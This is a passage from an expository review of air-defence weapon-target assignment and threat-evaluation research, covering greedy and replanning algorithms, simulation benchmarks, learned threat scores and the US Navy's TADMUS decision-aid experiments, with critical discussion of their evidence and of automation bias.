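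The choice of objective matters here too. For maximising the number of *effective* shots, meaning shots at threats that are still alive, the paper proves that a greedy rule achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible result. The corresponding greedy rule for killing every threat by a deadline has no such guarantee and can do arbitrarily badly in contrived cases, although both rules came close to the optimum in numerical tests. However, effective shots can still miss. A threat that is almost impossible to kill is likely to stay alive, so nearly every shot at it counts as effective, and a system that maximised effective shots could fire its interceptors where they do least good.

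### Replanning at every step

A more practical way to handle many targets is to plan the whole engagement, carry out only the first step, observe the result and plan again. Control engineers call this a *receding horizon*. Pytlak and colleagues applied it over three intervals, using the fast exact method for each plan, and compared it with a single static salvo in 200 simulated runs per case. The table shows the average surviving value when kill probabilities stayed constant.

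| Weapons | Targets | Static plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 62.6 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 19.7 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,332 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,884 | 4,762 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,531 |

With 400 weapons and 400 targets, feedback nearly halved the surviving value. About 40 targets survived under either plan, so the improvement came from killing higher-value ones. With 20 weapons and 80 targets, feedback brought no gain. A defender with so few weapons can give each its own target, which leaves few redundant shots to save. Shoot-look-shoot is therefore least useful to a heavily outnumbered defender.

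The planning formula used in these tests is crude because it adds up the surviving value in each interval separately, so a shot in the first interval does not reduce the danger the plan expects in the second. As a result, the program fired about a third of the weapons in each interval in every case. A planner that accounted for the effect of earlier shots might do better, and the results probably understate the value of feedback in that respect. On the other hand, the simulation favoured waiting by assuming that targets remained within reach for all three intervals, did no damage in the meantime and received no reinforcements.

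*Approximate dynamic programming* keeps the Bellman equation but replaces the exact future loss with an estimate. The simplest estimate is a weighted sum of features, such as the numbers of threats and interceptors left, with weights that a program adjusts over many simulated battles. According to Pytlak and colleagues, Dimitri Bertsekas and others applied this method to missile defence in 2000, using either such features or a neural network. Their model also decided how many interceptors to keep for later attacks. In 2017, Michael Davis and two co-authors estimated the loss at the point after the defender has chosen its shots but before it knows the results, which avoids averaging over every possible outcome when comparing choices.

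Pytlak and colleagues consider these methods slow because problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets took several hours to solve. That figure comes from the study published in 2000, so it is a poor guide to what current computers could do. Their own method is much faster, but its plans do not account for uncertainty about the future, and they describe the fully uncertain problem as open.

### Learned policies and opponents that react

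*Reinforcement learning* also trains a program on simulated engagements, rewarding it for good results. Training can take a long time, but afterwards the program chooses an assignment almost at once. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023) studied an attacker's version of the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*. Their program came close to the optimum and was 1,000 times faster than nonlinear integer programming. Branch-price-and-cut has since sped up exact solutions to the static problem by a similar factor or more, so the advantage over a good exact solver is likely to be much smaller.

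*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) reports better performance than selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact algorithm that runs to completion finds an optimal assignment, so another method can outperform it only by being faster or by finding a better assignment within a time limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the order in which to intercept drones, and *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a large language model to dynamic assignment.

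Learned policies are most promising for the dynamic problem, where exact methods fail and a simulator can include moving targets, later waves and imperfect sensors. Their weakness is that they provide no proof that a plan is optimal, as the prices did for 3.2. A designer can test a policy on thousands of simulated raids and still not know how it will perform in one that differs from all of them. One precaution would be to run a simple greedy rule alongside the policy and alert the operator when the policy's plan scores worse than the rule's.

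Simulated success rates also depend on what counts as a success. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), a matching algorithm assigned targets to defending drones and replanned as the attack unfolded. In the version without sensing uncertainty, the drones intercepted 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs. But the simulation counted an attacker as intercepted as soon as it came within a set distance of a defender, so the figure doesn't account for defenders that reach a target but fail to destroy it.

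All these models assume that the attacker does not react to the defence, but a real attacker may change course or hold back missiles in response. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, treats the attacking swarm as a rational opponent and looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Against evasive attackers in simulation, this raised the estimated chance of intercepting all of them from 94.6% to 96.8%. That is a worthwhile reduction of about two fifths in the failure rate, but the method controlled the defenders' flight paths as well as their targets, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from better assignment.

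### Interceptor cost and scarcity

The basic formula assigns no cost to weapons and requires the defender to use all of them. When kill probabilities were constant in the replanning test with 40 weapons and 20 targets, an average of 0.7 targets remained after two intervals, but the program still had to fire its last 13 weapons at whatever was left. Pytlak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would do this and suggest adding the cost of weapons to the objective.

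Norkin sets out the standard way to do so. If *b*ᵢ is the cost of firing weapon *i*, the defender minimises

expected surviving value + Σ *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ,

and may leave weapons unused. In the two-weapon example, weapon 1 reduces the expected surviving value by 6.8 when it fires at target 2. The defender should therefore keep it if its cost is above 6.8, and use only weapon 2, against target 1.

This requires a common unit for interceptors and damage. In the middle of a battle, an interceptor's value depends on the damage it could prevent later, and its purchase price can be a misleading measure of that. For the ship with the drone and the possible missile, keeping the second interceptor was worth 2.4 − 0.72 = 1.68, more than the 1.4 that firing it at the drone would have saved. If resupply were due before the missile could arrive, keeping it would be worth almost nothing. The price of the drone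 is irrelevant to this decision, though it matters to a government planning for a long war, in which interceptors can run short.

Norkin also describes a way to avoid the common unit. The defender sets a limit on total interceptor cost, finds the best assignment within it, and repeats this for a range of limits. The resulting curve shows how much extra protection each increase in spending provides, and a commander can choose a point on it before the battle. This still means trading interceptors against damage, but the commander can see the consequences before choosing.

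A cost term can also lead a system to leave a dangerous target alone while a suitable weapon is unused, as happens to target 2 when weapon 1 costs more than 6.8. To prevent this, Norkin adds an upper limit on each target's chance of survival. Such limits can make the overall result worse. If a commander required target 1's chance of survival to be at most 0.15, weapon 1 would have to fire at it, and the expected surviving value would rise from 3.2 to 7.4, the same as in the greedy assignment.

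## Simulation tests that compare the algorithms

To compare two methods fairly, researchers have to test both against the same raid. A real raid cannot be repeated, so nearly all published comparisons use simulation. Most compare methods of assigning weapons, because a program can calculate how good an assignment is. Methods of evaluating threats are harder to compare, because there is no list of correct threat values to check them against.

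### Comparing threat values

In 2008, the Swedish researchers Fredrik Johansson and Göran Falkman compared a Bayesian network with fuzzy rules for evaluating air threats. They found advantages and drawbacks in both and thought a hybrid looked promising.

Researchers cannot easily tell which algorithm is better from the outputs alone. In the earlier examples, the fuzzy rules and Bayes' rule with independent cues both gave track A a score of 0.54, but the match is a coincidence, because only the Bayesian value is a probability that A is hostile. Researchers can avoid this difference in scale by comparing only how each method ranks a set of tracks, but if the rankings differ, they still need a way to decide which is better.

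### Counting what survives

Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, proposed judging threat values by their consequences. Their testbed runs a threat evaluation algorithm on a simulated raid, passes the threat values to a weapon assignment module and measures how well the defended assets survive. One simple measure is

survivability = Σ *W*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *W*ₖ,

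where *W*ₖ is the value of asset *k*, and *s*ₖ is 1 if it survives and 0 if it does not.

This measures something a defender cares about, and it is not affected by errors in threat values that make no difference to the result. But the score also depends on the assignment module. In the earlier example with two weapons and targets worth 10 and 8, greedy search missed the best assignment. If a less accurate evaluator values the first target at 7 instead of 10, greedy search assigns weapon 1 to target 2, because that now removes more value (6.8 units against 6.3). This leads to the best assignment, so the less accurate evaluator scores higher. With an exact assignment method, both evaluators would lead to the same assignment and receive the same score.

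*Performance Evaluation of TEWA Systems for Improved Decision Support* (Johansson and Falkman, 2009) added the cost of the resources used as a second measure. In its experiments, changing one part of a system could make the whole system much more or less effective. A threat evaluation algorithm that does well in one system may therefore do badly in another.

Truter (2016), in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, a master's thesis at Stellenbosch University, similarly evaluated algorithms developed in South Africa for ground-based air defence. The framework simulates sensors, weapons, threats and defended assets together. Its threat evaluation models use distance, course, closest approach and altitude, so they provide little information about a threat's identity. Truter found limitations in the algorithms and proposed several remedies, including a new way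 to merge threat values, a different model of the weapons and a genetic algorithm for solving the assignment problem approximately.

The framework's four measures are survivability, economy, engagement effectiveness and adaptability. Truter demonstrated it on a detailed but hypothetical scenario. One such test can show that the parts work together, but not that the remedies would help in other scenarios.

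Truter also distinguishes evaluating a single scenario from running simulations in batches. Batches are useful because chance partly determines whether a shot hits. If an asset survives 91% of raids under one system and 87% under another, a researcher would need about 950 simulated raids per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Particle swarms and greedy search

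The most systematic comparisons of assignment algorithms use SWARD, an open-source testbed that Johansson and Falkman developed. SourceForge's *SWARD* page describes it as a tool for benchmarking weapon allocation algorithms against each other. SWARD generates problems from a random seed, so other researchers can recreate them exactly.

Early results agreed more clearly on small problems than on large ones. Johansson and Falkman (2010) compared ant colony, genetic and particle swarm algorithms with greedy search and found that all three did well on small and medium problems, but the time limit restricted their performance. According to *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, particle swarm optimisation suits target-based problems with up to about ten targets and ten firing units. Greedy search and a genetic algorithm that started from the greedy solution did better on larger problems.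 In *Real-time allocation of defensive resources to rockets, artillery, and mortars*, Johansson and Falkman (2010) again found that particle swarm optimisation produced good solutions to small problems, but a genetic algorithm did best on the largest.

The fullest figures come from Johansson and Falkman (2011), in *Real-time Allocation of Firing Units To Hostile Targets*. Each problem had five assets, and each algorithm had one second to find the assignment that maximised the expected value of the surviving assets. On small problems, with five to nine targets and as many firing units, the researchers could find the optimum by checking every possible assignment, of which there are 387,420,489 with nine of each. The particle swarm algorithm found the optimum in all 40 problems with up to eight targets, and fell short of it by an average of 0.2% with nine. Greedy search fell short by 0.3% to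 0.9%.

That figure is for the version of greedy search described earlier. A simpler version, which takes the weapons in a fixed order and gives each its best target, fell short by 2.9% to 6.6%. A new algorithm can therefore look much better with the simpler version as the baseline.

For larger problems, the researchers compared the algorithms with each other. The table shows the average expected value of the surviving assets over 100 problems of each size. The seeded swarm starts with half of its candidate solutions close to the greedy algorithm's solution.

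| Targets | Firing units | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm | Seeded swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 268.1 | 266.7 | 269.2 | 270.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 304.1 | 301.9 | 303.2 | 304.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 303.1 | 302.4 | 302.3 | 303.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 127.6 | 153.7 | 158.1 | 160.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 237.0 | 219.3 | 212.6 | 238.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 279.8 | 263.5 | 245.1 | 280.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 59.7 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 103.0 |
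| 30 | 20 | 135.7 | 147.9 | 128.6 | 155.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 208.1 | 186.2 | 150.7 | 208.6 |

The ordinary particle swarm beat greedy search in every case with ten firing units, even against 30 targets, and lost in all six cases with 20 or 30 units. The rule of "up to about ten targets" therefore does not hold here. The swarm probably did worse with more units because each unit adds a dimension to the search. With 30 targets, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible assignments for ten units and about 2 × 10⁴⁴ for 30 units. The swarm also treats target numbers as positions on a line, so it searches as if target 7 lay between targets 6 and 8, although the numbering is arbitrary.

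Greedy search did worst when targets outnumbered firing units. With 30 targets and ten units, the seeded swarm saved 73% more asset value than greedy search. When there were at least as many units as targets, the swarm's advantage was less than 1%. Greedy search works from a value for each target and does not consider whether another missile will destroy the protected asset anyway, so it can spread the defence over several assets and save few of them, as the even spread did in the earlier example with six interceptors.

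These small differences are hard to interpret. The standard deviations are between about 20 and 50, but most of that spread comes from differences between problems, and every algorithm was run on the same problems. A better test would use the difference between two algorithms on each problem, which the published tables do not include. The large gaps, such as 59.7 against 103.0, are clear without such a test.

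Branch-price-and-cut now finds exact solutions to the target-based problem so quickly that the choice between swarm and greedy search matters much less. Its published timings do not cover the asset-based problem, so the 2011 comparison is still useful there.

### Multi-criteria assignment against a simple rule

Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, compared a newer method with closest-threat-first, a rule they describe as typical of older systems. The rule takes the nearest threat and gives it the first available weapon that can reach it in time. Their own method scores every feasible pairing of weapon *i* and threat *j* as

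*U*ᵢⱼ = *w*₁*P*ᵢⱼ + *w*₂*T*ᵢⱼ + *w*₃*C*ᵢⱼ,

where *P* is the probability of interception, *T* reflects the time to spare and *C* the cost efficiency. A commander can change the weights, for instance by giving more weight to cost in a long campaign.

The simulated raid had 20 threats: ten drones, three loitering munitions (drones that wait in the air for a target), two cruise missiles, a ballistic missile and four unguided rockets. The defender had 12 missiles and three guns, all with generic characteristics. The researchers ran 150 simulations for each of three sets of weights. The table shows the averages for the balanced set.

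| Measure | Closest threat first | Multi-criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons assigned | 10.67 | 11.13 |
| Expected kills | 5.91 | 6.54 |
| Expected to get through | 14.09 | 13.46 |
| Average time to spare | 208 s | 478 s |
| Cost per expected kill | €728,000 | €664,000 |
| Total score (*U*) | 4.99 | 6.43 |

Expected kills rose by 10.7%. A little under half of the increase came from assigning more weapons, and the rest came from better pairings, which raised the average kill probability per shot from 0.55 to 0.59. The total score rose by 29%, but that is weak evidence, because the method chooses its assignments by that score and the simple rule ignores it.

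The baseline is also weak because the simple rule takes the first weapon that can reach the threat, even if a better one is free. Since each weapon in this simulation fires once and each threat receives at most one shot, maximizing expected kills is an ordinary assignment problem, which is easy to solve. Starý and colleagues could have reported that maximum to show whether 6.54 is close to it.

The method may also favour less dangerous threats. Its score has no term for the damage a threat would do, and danger affects the score only through the kill probability, which the model reduces for more dangerous threats. In the one run that the researchers show in detail, the highest scores were mostly for medium- and long-range missiles fired at threats 1 to 13. If the numbering follows the order of the scenario list, those threats are the drones and loitering munitions. That would also help to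 explain why the time to spare more than doubled, as slow targets take longer to arrive.

The method may therefore be getting more kills by choosing easier targets. The published averages do not separate kills by threat type, but the researchers have released their code, so others could check. They call the work a proof of concept and plan to add repeated engagements and the value of the defended assets.

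### Learned threat scores

A program that learns threat values from examples needs a *label* for each one, which is the value it should learn to give.

Taşdemir and Atan trained a neural network on 223 targets described by 26 criteria, including distance, speed, altitude and IFF status. Each of the network's ten hidden units multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The network then combines the ten results into one threat score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the scores and the labels.

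On the fifth of the targets held back for testing, the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the labels and a mean squared error of 0.0025. This sounds impressive, but the labels did not come from observing what aircraft did. The researchers collected threat scores from the results tables of 56 earlier studies. They also calculated a weighted sum of the 26 criteria for each target, and used the geometric mean of the two numbers as the label:

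label = √(published score × weighted sum).

For example, a published score of 0.8 and a weighted sum of 0.5 would give a label of 0.63. The weights in the sum reflect how often the earlier studies used each criterion, not how much officers rely on it. Distance gets 13.3%, IFF status 4.6% and intent 2.2%.

The network had to reproduce the weighted sum, which can be calculated directly from its inputs, and the scores that earlier researchers had produced with fuzzy rules, expert weights and other methods. Even perfect results on both tasks would not show that it can recognise hostile intent.

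The test may also have been easier than it looks. Only 1,552 of the 5,798 input values came from the earlier studies. The researchers filled in the other 73%, partly, they say, with averages or medians from targets with similar threat scores. If so, the inputs contained information about the scores the network had to predict, including those of targets in the test. The random split could also put targets from one study in both the training and test sets, which would let the network learn that study's way of scoring. A stricter test would hold back whole studies and fill in missing values without using the scores.

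Another concern is the small data set. A network with 26 inputs and ten hidden units has 281 adjustable parameters, and about 156 targets were available to train it. The researchers took precautions against overfitting, but a second result with the same settings gave a correlation of 0.946, and with five hidden units it fell to 0.888. They compared their network with earlier ones that used other data, but did not report how well the weighted sum alone would have predicted the labels, so it is unclear what the network added.

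A high correlation also does not guarantee a reliable ranking. A mean squared error of 0.0025 corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. In a demonstration with five combat aircraft, a bomber scored 0.73 and the other four scored between 0.59 and 0.64. The bomber stands out, but the order of the other four could easily be due to error. All five were already marked as foes, so the demonstration did not test the harder task of telling an attacker from a harmless aircraft.

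Published threat scores can be based on fictional tracks and expert judgement. *Threat Evaluation In Air Defense Systems Using Analytic Network Process* (Ünver and Gürbüz, 2019), one of the studies that Taşdemir and Atan cite, describes ten fictional tracks near one defended asset. Ünver and Gürbüz generated altitude, speed and several other inputs at random, and used expert comparisons to set the weights. Before scoring the tracks, they sorted them into hostile and non-hostile using yes-or-no questions about heading, flight plan, aircraft type, fire-control radar and countermeasures.

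Two of the tracks labelled hostile were commercial aircraft with no weapons, fire-control radar or countermeasures, heading towards the asset without a known flight plan. Both received the lowest threat values on the list, but a weapon assignment program that uses spare weapons on low-threat tracks would still fire at them. A network trained on such scores would learn to rate a lost airliner as a minor threat instead of no threat.

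*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* applied a language model to weapon assignment, where a simulator can at least score the result. If a language model instead rated threats from a description of each track, its ratings might agree closely with doctrine it had read, but researchers would still need cases with known intent to check whether the ratings were right.

### How the measure can decide the winner

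Suppose a simulation consists of 100 raids. In each, a missile heads for one asset and an unidentified aircraft approaches another. The aircraft is hostile in 20 of the raids and harmless in 80. Every interceptor has a kill probability of 0.7, and a hostile track that gets through destroys its asset. All three systems below fire at the missile, but they treat the aircraft differently:

- The *broad* system always fires two interceptors at each track.
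- The *strict* system also fires two at a time, but engages the aircraft only on strong evidence. It engages 15 of the 20 hostile aircraft and 4 of the 80 harmless ones.
- The *thrifty* system fires one interceptor at a time and needs less evidence. It engages 18 of the hostile aircraft and 24 of the harmless ones.

The numbers are fictional. The last three columns follow from these assumptions, but the agreement with officers' rankings is simply assumed.

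| System | Rank agreement with officers | Assets lost | Interceptors fired | Harmless aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.71 | 10.8 | 400 | 80 |
| Strict | 0.64 | 15.4 | 238 | 4 |
| Thrifty | 0.88 | 37.4 | 142 | 24 |

The broad system is best at protecting assets, the strict one at avoiding engagements with harmless aircraft, and the thrifty one at saving interceptors and agreeing with officers. The three systems rank in a different order in each column, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

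Combining the columns into one score requires deciding how much each one matters. Compared with the strict system, the broad one saves 4.6 more assets and engages 76 more harmless aircraft, or about 17 for each extra asset saved. Few commanders would accept that ratio in peacetime. But if every aircraft in the simulation were hostile, as in many published tests, the last column would contain only zeros and the broad system's main fault would be its use of interceptors.

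### Why rankings rarely carry over

A simulation's author decides which tracks are hostile, so the true intent of each track is known. But the author also decides how hostile tracks behave, often using the same assumptions about threatening behaviour that went into the algorithm. An evaluator that treats a fast, direct approach as hostile will do well against simulated attackers that always approach that way.

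Other sources of correct answers also have faults. Officers can rate the tracks, but experts disagree, and their rankings varied widely when Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 of them to rank 20 types of target. Researchers could instead wait to see what each aircraft does, but attacks are rare, and if the defender shoots an aircraft down, nobody observes what it would have done. In an exercise the pilots' orders are known, although a pilot told to play an attacker may not fly like a real one. Exercises that mixed such pilots with ordinary traffic would probably be the best available test of threat evaluation, if the software's designers did not help plan them.

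Weapon assignment has a clearer score, but that score depends on assumed kill probabilities, and changing them can reverse a ranking. One example is the earlier choice between spreading six interceptors over six missiles and concentrating them on the three aimed at one asset. With a kill probability *p*, spreading saves an average of 2*p*³ assets, while concentrating saves (1 − (1 − *p*)²)³. Concentrating was better at 0.5, but at 0.8 spreading is better, saving an average of 1.02 assets compared with 0.88. The two plans are equal at about 0.74, so a test that assumed 0.8 would favour the wrong plan for a defender whose real figure was 0.6.

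The test results depend on how kill probabilities vary between weapons, as well as on how high they are. SWARD draws each probability independently, so two identical launchers side by side can have very different chances of destroying the same target. Johansson and Falkman acknowledge that this is unrealistic. It may also exaggerate the benefit of elaborate algorithms, because a real battery with several launchers of one type is closer to the case of identical weapons, where greedy search is already optimal for the target-based problem.

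Shared benchmarks would let researchers compare algorithms on equal terms. Johansson and Falkman published their SWARD settings, hoping others would use the same problems. Starý and colleagues wrote their own simulator, perhaps partly because SWARD's problems do not include time or the cost of weapons. Without common problems, designers usually compare a new method only with the algorithms they chose to program.

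These comparisons have often been unconvincing. In 2011, Johansson and Falkman reviewed earlier work, including a study in which a particle swarm algorithm beat a genetic algorithm, but the test used a single problem with five targets and ten firing units. In another comparison, ant colony algorithms ran for two hours, far longer than any air defence crew could wait. A third study presented an algorithm without evaluating the quality of its solutions. Researchers also tend to spend more time tuning their own method than its rivals, which can give it an unintended advantage.

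None of these computational comparisons includes an operator. The simulated defender carries out every recommendation immediately, whereas a real officer may take ten seconds to read it, may reject it, or may accept it without checking. An algorithm that gains 1% in expected asset value but changes its recommendation every few seconds could easily do worse than greedy search when a person is in the loop.

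## Experiments with operators who use decision aids

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the frigate Stark failed to fire on an attacking aircraft and the cruiser Vincennes mistakenly shot down an airliner. Through the 1990s, researchers studied how officers make decisions under pressure, built a decision aid and tested it in a simulator.

*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the kind of problem the programme addressed. Warships increasingly worked close to coasts, where aircraft appear at short range and their behaviour has several plausible explanations. A pilot who does not answer radio warnings may be attacking, may only want to harass the ship, or may have no radio that can receive them.

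### Errors without the aid

The aid was for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence on the captain's behalf. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports an earlier analysis of how such officers work. In 87% of the exchanges about what was happening, the officers matched events to patterns they already knew. In 12% they built a story to explain events that fitted no pattern. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a standard tactic that applied.

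In simulator runs with the Navy's existing displays, officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and attributed warnings to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, regardless of later sensor data. Others judged a track by old intelligence or by how a similar track had behaved.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as a defensive measure not taken. They attribute many of these to overload. Errors of memory and errors of judgement need different remedies. A display can prevent errors of memory by keeping the data in view, but an officer who has settled on the wrong explanation may look at the right data and still misread it.

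### Six display modules

The prototype had six modules:

- *Track summary* gave the current bearing, range, course, speed and altitude of one track, and the aid's own assessment of it as a threat or non-threat.
- *Track history* plotted the track's past movement, with the reach of its likely weapons and of the ship's own.
- *Response manager* showed each planned action as a bar on a range scale, from the earliest to the latest useful moment, with a pointer for the track's present position.
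- *Basis for assessment* listed the evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions needed to accept it.
- *Comparison to normal values* used coloured squares to show which measurements fitted a typical threat or non-threat.
- *Track priority list and alerts* ranked the tracks that needed attention and gave the next action for each.

The basis for assessment was the most direct attempt to prevent a mistaken shootdown. For track A, the aircraft from the earlier examples, the basis might contain the following.

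| Assessment | Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | No IFF reply, outside its air lane, descending | Weather radar, civilian airport of origin | It carries a weapon |
| Not a threat | Weather radar, civilian airport of origin | No IFF reply, outside its air lane, descending | The transponder has failed, and the crew has a harmless reason to descend |

The two rows have the same evidence but differ in their assumptions. The captain can also use these assumptions to decide what to do next. For example, if the threat assessment depends on A carrying a weapon, the captain can send a friendly aircraft to check.

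Hutchins and colleagues distinguish *status displays*, which describe the situation, from *command displays*, which tell the user what to do. They cite an experiment by Andre and Wickens in which people did better with a status display. The proposed explanation was that a bare command forces users to infer the reasons for it. Officers had also told the TADMUS team that they wanted to see raw data before deciding to fire. The prototype therefore filtered little and left the decision to the officers. Its response manager, however, combined both display types by naming an action and showing why it was now possible.

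### The controlled evaluation

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team worked through four crowded and ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the aid alongside the existing displays and two with the existing displays alone, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and conditions so that practice would not favour either condition.

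Observers who checked once a minute found officers attending to the aid 66% of the time, mostly to the track summary, track history and response manager. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

At set points in each scenario, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the aid named significantly more of the experts' critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario the teams did not differ, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. The early gain matters because a captain who notices a track sooner has more options besides firing.

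Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not differ from teams without it in how often they warned tracks or illuminated them with radar. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would take these provocative steps later, and some of their experts argued afterwards that a captain with a clear picture might reasonably hold back. That may be true, but the same argument could have been used to explain either a rise or a fall in warnings, so the null result is not evidence that the aid helped.

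The results for communication are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but in the results the significant fall was in messages that passed on sensor data (*t*(15) = 2.16, *p* ≈ 0.047). Clarifying messages made up about a fifth of the traffic, with no reported difference in their overall rate. The share of messages about critical tracks did not change significantly.

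A p-value that close to 0.05 is weak evidence. The researchers sorted messages into six categories, and if the aid had no effect, six independent tests would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Judging by the 15 degrees of freedom, the analysis also appears to have treated 16 pairs of runs as independent, although they came from only eight teams.

The larger gap, which bears on the programme's purpose, is that the published results do not report how many harmless or friendly aircraft teams engaged with and without the aid. Officers rated the basis for assessment module highly for avoiding such engagements. They may well be right, but the rating is an opinion, and they used this module less than those in the top half of the screen. Without these counts, more defensive action against real threats could reflect either better judgement or a greater readiness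 to act against everything.

The experiment also tested the aid as a whole, so it cannot show which modules helped. The module with the coloured squares had mixed results. Officers disliked the squares and did not use them as intended, and the designers removed them from the next version. But the researchers credit the module's readout of radar emissions and IFF data with reducing the number of questions officers asked about those cues.

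The second version joined the map to the track displays, as officers had asked. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Schmorrow (1998) set three goals for it: users should complete 90% of their tasks, find it at least somewhat easy to use, and be at least somewhat satisfied. It met only the satisfaction goal. Every participant enjoyed working with it, so enjoyment can be a poor guide to whether people can operate a system correctly.

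### The aid combined with training

In 1999, when half of the teams had taken part, Johnston, Paris and Smith described the programme's last experiment in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. They expected that teams with both the aid and special training would act faster and more accurately, rank threats better, work together better, feel less strain and find the aid useful. The paper contains no results to test these hypotheses.

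*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports results from 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received training in decision-making and teamwork, and their captains and tactical action officers also had a decision aid. The other eight teams had neither. The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, though they tried to balance the teams' specialties.

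A rater who did not know which teams had received the training and the aid scored the trained teams significantly higher on information exchange, communication and leadership. The difference in how well team members supported one another was not statistically significant.

The main measure combined performance with workload, which each officer reported by rating mental, physical and time demands, effort and frustration. The researchers expressed both as *z*-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below average, and calculated

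efficiency = (*z* for performance − *z* for workload) / √2.

A team member scores 0.71 if the team performs half a standard deviation above average and the member's workload is half a standard deviation below average. The member gets the same score if the team's performance is average and the member's workload is a full standard deviation below average. Readers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether the officers defended the ship better or just found the work easier.

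| Role | Training and aid | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and tactical action officer | 0.199 | −0.315 |
| Other four team members | −0.049 | 0.081 |

The researchers found that the effect of the training and aid differed significantly between the two roles, and concluded that the aid had helped the officers who used it. But everyone in a team shares one performance score, so a difference between roles within a team can come only from workload. The table implies that the two senior officers reported workload about 0.35 standard deviations below their teammates' with the aid and training, and about 0.56 above without them. This is decent evidence that the aid and training together eased the senior officers' work, but the comparison between roles does not measure the quality of their decisions.

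The clearest evidence about decisions comes from the planning and execution of responses, where the efficiency score was 0.115 with the aid and training and −0.158 without them. The largest gain was in responses that were correct but late. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more deliberate work. It might also mean that teams eventually took actions they would otherwise have forgotten, which would fit the earlier errors of omission. Against a threat like track B, with 80 seconds to closest approach, a late response may be useless even if it is correct.

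The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the aid from that of the training, because every team had both or neither. The 1999 plan describes five more teams that used the aid without the training in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure, and proposes comparing their teamwork with that of the other groups. The 2002 paper does not report this comparison or two other planned measurements, the officers' threat priorities and the tactical action officer's eye movements.

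### Separating the aid from practice

Practice can distort any comparison in which the same people work with and without an aid. Suppose, in a fictional example, that 14 operators each complete one session with the aid and one without. Practice adds eight tracks to the number an operator classifies in the second session, and the aid adds four. Operators who use the aid second will classify 12 more tracks with it than without it, while those who use it first will classify four fewer. With seven operators in each order, the average gain is still four, but it would not be significant in a simple paired test, even if the operators were otherwise identical. If eight use the aid second and six use it first, practice raises the average gain to 5.1.

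An analysis that accounts for order can remove much of this problem, but it is harder to correct for what operators learn from the aid itself. Someone who uses the aid first may notice which cues it relies on and keep checking them without it, which would make the aid look less useful than it was.

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes a later experiment in which twenty-eight military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, alternating between missions with and without a decision aid. Both conditions therefore included early and late attempts, which limited the effect of practice. The aid prompted users to switch tasks and let the team redistribute work. Cognitive efficiency, a measure of the balance between workload and performance similar to the one in the last TADMUS experiment, was higher in missions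 with the aid. This result supports using aids to manage attention, but it has less bearing on whether people can tell good threat assessments from bad ones.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. It matters even with a reliable aid, because hostile aircraft are rare. For illustration, suppose 20 of 1,000 tracked aircraft are hostile, and an aid correctly classifies 95% of both the hostile and the harmless ones. It will mark 19 hostile and 49 harmless aircraft as hostile, so 72% of its warnings will be wrong.

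An officer who rejects 80% of the wrong warnings and 10% of the right ones leaves about 10 harmless and 17 hostile tracks on the list. If automation bias causes the officer to reject only 40% of the wrong warnings, the number of harmless aircraft at risk nearly triples to 29, even though the aid's accuracy is unchanged.

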